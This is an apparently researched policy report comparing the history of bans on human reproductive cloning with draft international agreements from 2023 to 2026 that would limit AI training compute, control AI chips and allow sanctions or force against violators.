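Around the time of the UN negotiations, UNESCO counted 21 countries with explicit laws against reproductive cloning and eight more that interpreted their existing laws as forbidding it, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, which is later but undated, counts about 46 countries with formal bans, less than a quarter of the world's countries. Its list of examples omits China, which made reproductive cloning a crime in 2021, so the number is probably higher now. Most of the countries without a law have few laboratories that could attempt cloning.

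*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found no two with identical rules. France and Germany banned both reproductive and research cloning. Greece banned only reproductive cloning, Israel had a moratorium on it, and India relied on guidelines. In Ireland, the only possible obstacle to cloning was a constitutional provision that might not have applied.

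The United States has never had a federal ban on human cloning, because Congress remained divided over research cloning. By about 2005, twelve states had passed their own cloning laws, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, and some allowed research cloning. The FDA maintains that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission. Some members of Congress doubted the agency's legal authority, which was one reason they wanted a statute.

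The United States has gone almost thirty years without a national ban on human cloning, and nobody there is known to have cloned a child, even though the country has many of the world's best biologists and a large private fertility industry. This makes it harder to credit legal bans for the absence of cloned children. The FDA's inspection in West Virginia shows that a regulator could interrupt an attempt without such a ban, but that attempt had little chance of succeeding anyway.

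### How often cloning works

Dolly was the only lamb from 277 cloned embryos, of which 29 developed well enough to transfer to ewes, according to the National Academies' *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects*, which covers experiments up to August 2001. In another sheep experiment in the tables, 14 lambs were born alive. Seven died within 30 hours and four more within twelve weeks.

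Monkeys are a better guide to humans, and they proved harder to clone. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, long-tailed macaques called Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The researchers used more than 400 eggs and transferred 260 embryos, according to GeekWire. The two monkeys came from 79 embryos made with cells from a fetus, according to CGTN's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys in world first*. The other embryos, made with cells from adult monkeys, led to two births, and both infants died within hours. The failure with adult cells matters because anyone who wants to copy a living person has to start from that person's cells.

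A year later, the same laboratory did clone a monkey that had already been born. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports five births from 325 embryos.

The team then tried rhesus monkeys, with worse results. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes why. The embryos looked healthy before transfer, and in one test 10 of 21 reached the blastocyst stage, a hollow ball of cells about a week old. But only 35 of 484 cloned embryos implanted in the womb, about half the rate for embryos made by injecting sperm into eggs. Most of the 35 died around the fortieth day of pregnancy.

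A body cell's DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and the egg has to reset them before the embryo can develop normally. Liao and colleagues found that the resetting was incomplete and the clones' placentas were abnormal. They therefore moved the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, into the outer shell of an ordinary fertilised embryo, which forms most of the placenta. This produced a healthy male that was more than two years old when they wrote the paper.

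| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Born alive | Alive when results were published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques, cells from a fetus (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques, cells from adults (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Macaques, cells from a gene-edited monkey (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
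| Rhesus monkey, replacement placenta (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Scientists have cloned human embryos in the laboratory but have not reported a confirmed pregnancy. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. He had used more than 2,000 human eggs, but he fabricated the data. In 2008 Stemagen, a Californian company, made five cloned embryos from adult skin cells and destroyed them to confirm that they were clones. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, using as few as two eggs per cell line. A team co-led by Robert Lanza made cloned human embryos from an adult's cells in 2014, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Broken barrier* (2018).

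Technical difficulty alone is almost enough to explain why no cloned child was born for more than a decade after Dolly. It is a weaker explanation today. The 2019 experiment needed 13 surrogates for each monkey born. If the same ratio held for people and each surrogate cost $100,000, a cloned child would cost at least $1.3 million. Claude Vorilhon, the Raëlian leader, said in 2000 that one couple would pay $1.5 million to clone their dead daughter.

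Money would not remove the risk of repeated miscarriages or of babies dying soon after birth. Mu-ming Poo, who helped supervise the Shanghai work, said in 2018 that the technical barrier to cloning primates, including humans, had been broken, but that nobody intended to use the method on people. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British cloning expert, said the procedure was very inefficient and hazardous, and that trying to produce a cloned baby would be "a very foolish thing".

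### Who wanted a cloned child?

Clonaid's founders expected a million customers, including infertile couples, gay couples and people who hoped to live on through a copy of themselves. But most infertile couples already had a better option in in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which doctors had used since 1978. From the early 1990s, doctors could also inject a single sperm into an egg, which let many men with very few sperm become fathers. Either method produces a child related to both parents, whereas a clone gets its nuclear genes from only one person. Cloning would mainly have helped people who had no usable eggs or sperm and refused to use a donor's.

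Bereaved parents probably wanted cloning most, as the West Virginia laboratory suggests. But a clone of a dead child would be a different child with the same genes. Fertility doctors made this point at the time and said Vorilhon was offering parents false hope.

Some demand for cloned children might appear if the procedure were safe and legal, since people already pay to clone pets. An American company, ViaGen, charges about $50,000 to clone a dog, and owners buy the service even though the new dog has no memory of them. Like cloning, IVF met moral opposition and lacked public funding in its early years, but it spread because it worked and millions of people wanted children. Human cloning has had neither a working procedure nor millions of people who want it, and commercial demand for it is far smaller than for AI.

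### Reputation, licences and research money

The people most able to clone a child risked their careers by trying. Italian medical bodies warned Antinori in 2001 that he could lose the right to practise if he went ahead. He kept making announcements despite the warning, but it may have discouraged colleagues from joining him.

Scientists who wanted to do research cloning had a further reason to avoid reproductive cloning, since it could provoke a ban on their own work. When Clonaid made its claim, Lanza, then at a company that cloned human cells for medical research, warned that a real cloned baby could cause public unrest and lead to a ban on medical cloning too. Stemagen's chief executive, Samuel Wood, said that using its method for reproduction was unethical and illegal. A total ban would have weakened this reason, because researchers would have had no lawful cloning work to protect.

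Funding rules had a more limited effect. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March 1997, and Congress had already barred it for research that creates or destroys embryos. Neither rule bound private companies, and the Oregon team did its human work without federal money. The restrictions probably slowed research and kept some laboratories out, but knowledge still accumulated where research cloning was legal, and the ban on cloned children never covered most of what someone would need to know to make one.

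Scientists also found a substitute for research cloning. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. Many researchers switched to this method, including Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly. The new method, rather than a treaty, left far fewer laboratories with a reason to practise human nuclear transfer.

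### The scientist who broke a similar rule

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers he recruited had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the babies had little to gain. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019.

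An international summit of scientists declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited children before the safety questions were settled. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade changing an embryo's genes for reproduction, but carried no specific criminal penalty. He Jiankui and his colleagues forged ethics documents to get round the rules. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues.

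China then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. The law took effect more than three years after Zhong Zhong was born. In the meantime, the scientists at the Shanghai laboratory, the most successful at cloning monkeys, had only administrative rules and their own professional standards to hold them back. They are not known to have tried cloning a person.

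The comparison suggests that stigma alone is a weak barrier. Heritable gene editing met much the same disapproval as cloning, yet one ambitious scientist ignored it within about six years of the invention of CRISPR, the editing tool he used. The main difference was that gene editing was easier. He needed a small team, a cheap laboratory technique and ordinary IVF, and the first pregnancy produced twins. Judging by the monkey results, a cloner would have had to recruit a dozen or more women for each birth and explain the miscarriages to them.

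He Jiankui's punishment has probably deterred others, but it came after the births. The Chinese authorities could have acted earlier only if somebody had reported him, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not alert them.

### UNESCO tries again

In 2008 UNESCO reopened the question of a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. A working group from its bioethics committee of independent experts recommended a treaty that September. By June 2009 the group had decided that a treaty would be premature, but in October 2010 it again favoured a treaty or moratorium.

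Governments were reluctant to repeat the UN dispute. Langlois observed that the American delegation at the 2010 meeting could not see why the idea had been raised again. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One of the experts asked them why a treaty was premature in 2010 if it had been timely in 2001. The experts then disagreed in 2011, and their chair refused to take a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus. UNESCO dropped the proposal.

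The chair thought agreement would always be impossible because the underlying dispute was about the status of the early embryo. Langlois blames procedure more. The committee's public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour, and a strict consensus rule gave every member a veto. She suggests that governments could share their laws and test proposals in workshops before negotiating a text, as the UN did successfully with its principles on business and human rights.

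Better procedure might have helped, but it was not enough in 2015. The experts that year recommended a binding ban, and the government representatives called their advice "pertinent and timely", but UNESCO did not start drafting a treaty, and its next work programme did not mention cloning. A lack of urgency seems to explain this better than the dispute over embryos. Many of the countries able to attempt cloning already had laws against it, no cloned child had appeared, and a government that spent years on a treaty would have had few visible results.

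### Cloned bodies without brains

Commercial interest returned in a different form in 2025 and 2026. In *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) discussed using stem cells to grow "bodyoids", human or animal bodies that could not be conscious or feel pain. Bodyoids might supply organs or replace animals in drug tests, but Charlesworth and colleagues described the ethical concerns as substantial, especially for human bodies.

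In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the Californian company R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup human bodies. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) quotes the report and the company's later statement that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not live primates. According to Slashdot's *Startup Pitches 'Brainless Clones' To Serve the Role of Backup Human Bodies*, investors said that a main purpose of the company's fundraising was to try the techniques in monkeys from a base in the Caribbean. Silicon Canals reported that R3 Bio denies that it intends to create human clones and calls such allegations "categorically false".

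Nobody has shown that such a body is possible. If it were, a great many people might want cloning for a matching organ or a longer life, whereas few need a cloned child, and some of them are very rich. Existing laws might not cover it. A ban on placing a cloned embryo in a woman would not clearly apply to a body grown in an artificial womb, if anyone built one that could do this. The European protocol might ban it only in countries whose law counts a body without a brain as a human being.

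### How much credit the law deserves

The lack of any confirmed case is fairly good evidence that the people known to have tried to clone a child failed. They wanted fame or customers, and a DNA test confirming a clone would have brought them both. Nobody can rule out, however, that a cloned child exists in secret.

Until about 2013, the law probably made little difference to whether anyone cloned a child. Clonaid, Antinori and Zavos were not obeying any ban, and there is no sign that they could have succeeded even if every country had allowed cloning. Most of the skilled scientists who might have done better did not want to clone a child, because of concerns about safety and reputation that they would have had even without a law. The law may have strengthened those concerns by confirming that cloning a child was a serious wrong, but that effect is hard to separate from the disapproval that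 produced the laws.

Since the monkey experiments of 2018 and 2019, the law has probably mattered more. A rich and determined customer might now find a method that works occasionally. The customer would still need egg donors, a dozen or more surrogates, embryologists and a clinic willing to risk its licence. Any of these people could report the project, and in a country with a criminal ban the organisers could go to prison. Bans on cloning are easier to enforce because cloning works so badly. If the replacement-placenta method turns out to be reliable, a cloner will need fewer women and accomplices, and will find it much easier to work in secret, as He Jiankui did.

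## 2023 to 2026: draft AI agreements and their rules for outsiders and violators

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA to oversee it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed a similar idea within weeks, and "an IAEA for AI" became a common slogan. The slogan described an inspectorate but not the rule that inspectors would enforce. The IAEA had existed for almost thirteen years before the NPT gave it a general prohibition to check. Until then, it could inspect only what each country had agreed to let it see. Since the 2023 proposals, several groups have tried to write such a prohibition for AI.

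### A compute cap, a chip agreement and a conditional pause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was one of the first full drafts. Its parties would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, and of AGI and superintelligence at any level of compute. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal under safety rules such as outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute.

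Some clauses closely follow the NPT. The parties would negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race, much as Article VI of the NPT requires for nuclear weapons. They would also negotiate to create an inspection agency. Until that agency exists, governments would declare their own large concentrations of chips and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response. The text forbids transferring a banned AI system to anyone, but its main articles don't restrict chip sales to non-parties.

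Miotti's cap would have applied to products already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). That is twenty times the cap. Because the treaty would have banned the use of models above the cap as well as their training, the leading AI companies would have had to withdraw their best models, whereas the NPT let its most powerful members keep the weapons they had.

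Belfield's own proposal relies on controlling the supply of chips. Each country would regulate its most advanced AI developers, and an international agency would certify that that country's rules were good enough. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certificate could not import state-of-the-art AI chips. Belfield calls this an NPT for AI, but it is closer to the nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule, which made full inspection a condition of trade. Belfield's agreement would impose such a condition from the start.

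Suppliers of AI chips may also find it easier to act together than nuclear suppliers do. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies. The threat to withhold chips is much weaker against a country that can make its own, as China is learning to do. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could run the largest training projects together. If they did so while denying chips to other countries, those countries could repeat India's complaint about the NPT, that it restrained weak countries while leaving strong ones free to continue.

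*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would allow AI development above a compute threshold as long as it passed audits of the models and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could all sign this treaty because it bans nothing in advance. But they would face the same disagreement later if an institute wanted to pause a particular project and the developer's government did not.

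### The draft for a coalition led by the United States and China

The most detailed text so far is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues say that their numbers are best guesses and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

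The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the practical limits depend on compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must disclose its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
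| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |

The upper limit is so low that training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion words or parts of words would take about six times as much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the level of good models from 2025 because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

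Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer who stayed under the chip limit would struggle to exceed the training limit.

Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. As in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, inspectors would not have to work out what the owner intends.

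The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run small enough to need no permission could match one at the forbidden level after a little over four years. Governments would therefore have to stop people from developing better general training methods, ways to train on scattered chips, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish research that the coalition had prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal.

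### How its clauses compare with the NPT's

| | NPT | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Five states may keep nuclear weapons, and the others may not acquire them | No party may build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it |
| Supply to non-parties | Permitted under safeguards | Presumption against selling AI chips or the machines that make them |
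| Verification | Left to separate agreements with the IAEA | Continuous monitoring of declared chips, inspections and national intelligence |
| Decisions | No permanent body of its own | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, acting by consensus |
| Amendment | Needs a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state, and binds only states that ratify it | Takes effect when the Executive Council agrees |
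| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

Nobody has superintelligence, so an agreement can ban it for everyone and needs no privileged class like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher adds that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. A government that accepts this has no reason to want an exemption unless it thinks it could control a superintelligence.

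However, the draft has its own inequalities. Companies could keep running models they had already trained, but nobody could train a new one of the same size. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit. A country without one when the agreement began would have to rely on models from elsewhere, many of them American or Chinese. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date similarly gave a permanent advantage to the countries that had moved first, at the expense of later ones such as India. The effect would be milder for AI because anyone can download some of these models, and a chatbot gives a country less power than a nuclear weapon does.

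The United States and China would also have powers that no state has under the NPT. Medium-sized training runs in every member country would need their inspectors' approval, and their governments would receive all the information that the coalition's technical body collected. Together they could amend the agreement for all members. This would be lawful because members would have consented to the procedure when they joined, though the other governments would have no vote on future rules. It would also let the limits keep up with the technology, whereas the NPT is so difficult to amend that its parties have never done so.

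Outsiders would face much stricter trade rules than under the NPT. The coalition would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, and outsiders would need its permission to buy other advanced chips, including the kinds used in smartphones. They might still rent monitored AI chips over the internet. Members could buy AI chips fairly freely, but any sale of chip-making machines, even to another member, would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues want to stop a country from joining, building a chip industry with other members' help and then leaving, which the NPT does not prevent countries from doing with nuclear technology.

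Taiwan is a special case because its company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and China would not accept Taiwan as a state party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan does not count as a party to the NPT today but accepts IAEA inspection through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for chips.

The rules for inspecting the two leading countries are the draft's weakest point. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection", which must begin within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters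 of the treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft's Executive Council must also agree before it can find a country in violation, which gives the United States and China the same protection that the Soviet Union demanded in 1946.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies to detect violations, as Cold War arms control partly did. The draft bars each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar monitoring methods, and requires members to offer asylum to people who report violations. A side that suspected cheating could leave the agreement or act alone. Both responses would be less likely if a rule let either country demand an inspection of the other, within the existing limit of 20 a year.

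The withdrawal clause copies the NPT's language about "extraordinary events" but is meant to remove the advantage that North Korea gained by leaving that treaty. During the one-year notice period, a departing state would have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad or make them permanently unusable. A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either option would also let a rival disable computers on which a country's economy might depend.

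### The duty to help, or not impede, action against outsiders

Article I of the draft requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members do not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. The NPT has no such clause. Scher and colleagues included it because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, whereas the world survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea getting nuclear weapons despite the NPT.

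Article XII describes the measures, which also apply to parties that cheat. Except in an emergency, governments would begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

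Sanctions and export bans fit the consent rule, but the use of force is harder to reconcile with it. Countries that have no right to attack an outsider cannot gain that right by signing a treaty with each other. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives the Charter's limits on force priority over obligations under other treaties.

Scher and colleagues base their clause on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence. They argue that the threat could develop so fast that a country would have to act before superintelligence existed. Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", though some governments also claim a right to strike first against an attack that is about to happen. A training run is hard to describe as an actual or imminent attack, because the developer may not intend to attack anyone and may not know what the model will be able to do. Israel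 claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the Charter.

The draft's commentary also cites precedents such as the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that governments sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but they don't establish that doing so is legal.

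The force clause could endanger the rest of the agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as one of these rules. Article 44 does not let the parties save such a treaty by removing the offending clause. A government that wanted to escape the training limits could therefore argue that the force clause makes the whole agreement void. A country that joined under threat of attack could also argue, under Article 52, that its consent did not count. The drafters could reduce both risks by limiting Protective Actions to those that the Charter permits, but this would weaken the threat.

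The clause also covers more than its stated purpose requires. Suppose a country that never joined trains a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The country has broken no promise, and its model may be less capable than those American companies still run. But the training run exceeds the limit and lacks the coalition's permission, so the draft treats it as an attempt to build superintelligence. The proportionality requirement should prevent an attack here, but the presumption of guilt makes one easier to justify.

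A strike on a country outside the agreement could start a war, because only parties promise not to retaliate. The country's allies outside the agreement would not be bound either, and some of the countries that could build large data centres have nuclear weapons. The attacker would also judge its own evidence, and the American and British governments were wrong in 2003 about Iraq's weapons programmes. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so an American or Chinese attacker could block a finding against itself.

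Scher and colleagues reply that countries will act against a threat of this size whether or not a treaty mentions it. Most agreements leave the possibility of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues think it is safer to state it, because a government considering a secret project would know what to expect and the text could limit the response. They describe strikes as a last resort and compare the danger of one superintelligence to that of a large nuclear war. If they are right about the danger, even a serious risk of a limited war could be worth taking.

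That argument justifies force only when the evidence of a dangerous project is very good, and it does not justify leaving the decision to one government. A better legal route would be a Security Council resolution that made the training limits binding on every UN member, as the Council's 2006 order was on North Korea. The United States and China hold two of the five vetoes, so an agreement between them would remove two of the most likely obstacles. Russia, Britain or France could still veto it, and the Council might be slow, but a resolution would bind states that had not consented to the agreement and could lawfully authorize force.

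The draft would concentrate chips at declared sites partly to make them easier to monitor and, "if necessary", to disable. Iran fears that nuclear inspections help its enemies choose targets, but under this draft, making the sites easier to attack would be one purpose of declaring them. A government that expected to stay on good terms with Washington and Beijing might accept this, but one that feared either would have a strong reason to stay out or hide some of its chips.

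### Sabotage without a treaty

In March 2025, eight months before the MIRI draft, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a way to restrain AI projects by threats alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and possibly, in the end, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back from making such a bid.

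The strategy has no parties or outsiders, so it needs nobody's consent. It requires only that each government fear a rival might get superintelligence first, not that governments agree it could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety says the strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthening each country's chip industry.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone would notice, while sabotage has to come before a rival's AI becomes too powerful, and nobody knows exactly when that would be. A government would have to guess which of its projects a rival would tolerate, and the rival would have to guess what was happening inside foreign data centres. A wrong guess by either could lead to an unnecessary attack or a response that came too late.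 A country could also protect itself by hiding and scattering its chips, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues' draft keeps the threat of sabotage but adds a published limit, inspections and a list of milder steps to try first. These additions could make a mistaken attack less likely. But if the United States or China broke the limits, the other would have to decide for itself whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival, much as it would under deterrence alone.

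### Proposals from late 2026

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed pausing AI training by changing which chips factories make. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, factories would spend about ten years making "inference-only" chips instead of chips that can train advanced models. Inference-only chips run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training new ones. The ban would then apply to a product that only a few companies can make, rather than to training, which inspectors must watch continuously. Halting production would leave the existing training chips in data centres, however, and Scher and colleagues regard finding those as essential.

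In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can limit the development and release of advanced AI in ways that allow for reporting, verification and independent audits.

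How much enforcement such a model needs depends on what "rational" means. If each government most wants mutual restraint, but would rather race than hold back alone, good inspections may be enough, because each will keep to the limits once it can see that the other is doing so. If each would most like to race ahead while the other holds back, the agreement also needs penalties. Both may still prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each will cheat if it expects to get away with it.

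None of these texts is close to becoming law. In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026, Robert Trager of Oxford University sees little hope for now that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international standards body, modelled on those that govern global finance, as a realistic first step.

### Could the scope of a ban divide its supporters?

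The UN lost its chance of a treaty against cloning children because one camp insisted on banning research cloning as well. Scher and colleagues' draft risks losing support in a similar way. They note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Signers could still object to a law against publishing a better training method, or to a limit below the size of models people already use.

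Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They would still restrict it because permitted work could make the forbidden last step too easy, a reason similar to the practical argument for banning research cloning. The argument is stronger for AI if methods keep improving at the rate they cite. A ban on superintelligence alone would also be almost impossible to enforce, because a developer might discover only after training that its system was superintelligent.

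AI negotiators would have more room to compromise than the cloning negotiators did. Many opponents of research cloning thought it wrong in itself, whereas Scher and colleagues object to a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP because of what it might lead to. Governments could therefore bargain over the compute threshold, the list of restricted research and the exemptions. The draft also describes a possible path in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China. Unlike supporters of a total cloning ban, Scher and colleagues would apparently accept a weak agreement on the way to a strong one. People who want only a narrow ban might still prefer no agreement to the full draft.

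The other designs would divide people differently. Miotti's cap would probably lose the support of people who want to stop superintelligence but keep the chatbots they use. A halt to making training chips would also stop new models for medicine, unless the plan left some capacity for them. Belfield's chip agreement doesn't forbid any level of AI, so countries would argue about who gets to certify whom. The conditional treaty may attract the most signatures, but it would be tested the first time an institute ordered a pause. If Chinese and American institutes judged similar models differently, one country's developers would have to stop while the other's continued.

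The use of force could divide supporters too. A government might accept every limit on training and still refuse to endorse strikes on a country that had not joined, especially an ally. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and Türkiye proposed a UN convention. A framework convention usually sets out general aims and leaves stricter duties to later protocols, which countries can join separately. The Council of Europe added its cloning ban to an existing convention through such a protocol. Drafters of an AI agreement could put the training limits in one protocol and action against outsiders in another, so that a government could join the first without the second. Scher and colleagues would probably object that this weakens the threat their agreement depends on.

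## 2023 to 2026: whether AI chips can be inspected as uranium is

These draft agreements mostly limit training, which an inspector can't see from outside a building. The drafts would therefore control AI chips, much as the IAEA looks for bomb programmes by accounting for uranium and plutonium. Inspectors who know where the chips are and what they are running can work out whether anyone has enough spare compute for a forbidden training run.

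### Few factories and few suppliers

Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three TSMC factories run the process that most of them need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three makers of the fast memory that goes with the processor, and only one maker, ASML in the Netherlands, of the machines that print the finest circuits.

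Chip production is easier to control than uranium production. Many countries have uranium ore, and Iraq and Pakistan both built enrichment plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. China is developing its own chip supply chain, so an agreement would need inspectors there as well as in Taiwan.

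### Finding the chips that already exist

About 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100 and worked together at half their top speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft allows for one training run, in about half an hour. They are probably scattered among many owners, but a violator would need only a small share of the world's chips to exceed that limit.

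Under that draft, the search would begin with a declaration, as IAEA safeguards do. Owners would report every cluster of more than 16 H100s, and officials would check the reports against manufacturers' sales records. Governments could also buy chips from owners or offer cheap electricity at monitored sites. They might buy broken chips too, so that nobody could repair and secretly use them. Inspectors could then compare the factories' past output with the chips that countries had declared, as the IAEA did with South Africa's uranium.

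Large sites are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Their figure comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better, though a determined government might hide a site of that size. Detection quickly becomes harder for smaller sites, yet 1,000 H100s running at half speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. To find sites like that, governments would depend mainly on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

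Smuggled chips are especially likely to be missing from the records. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that mostly reflects how little outsiders know. A month later, American prosecutors announced a case over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. An agreement that let China buy chips openly would reduce the demand for smuggling. But the Chinese authorities would have to find the chips already smuggled in, and Washington would have to believe that China had declared them all.

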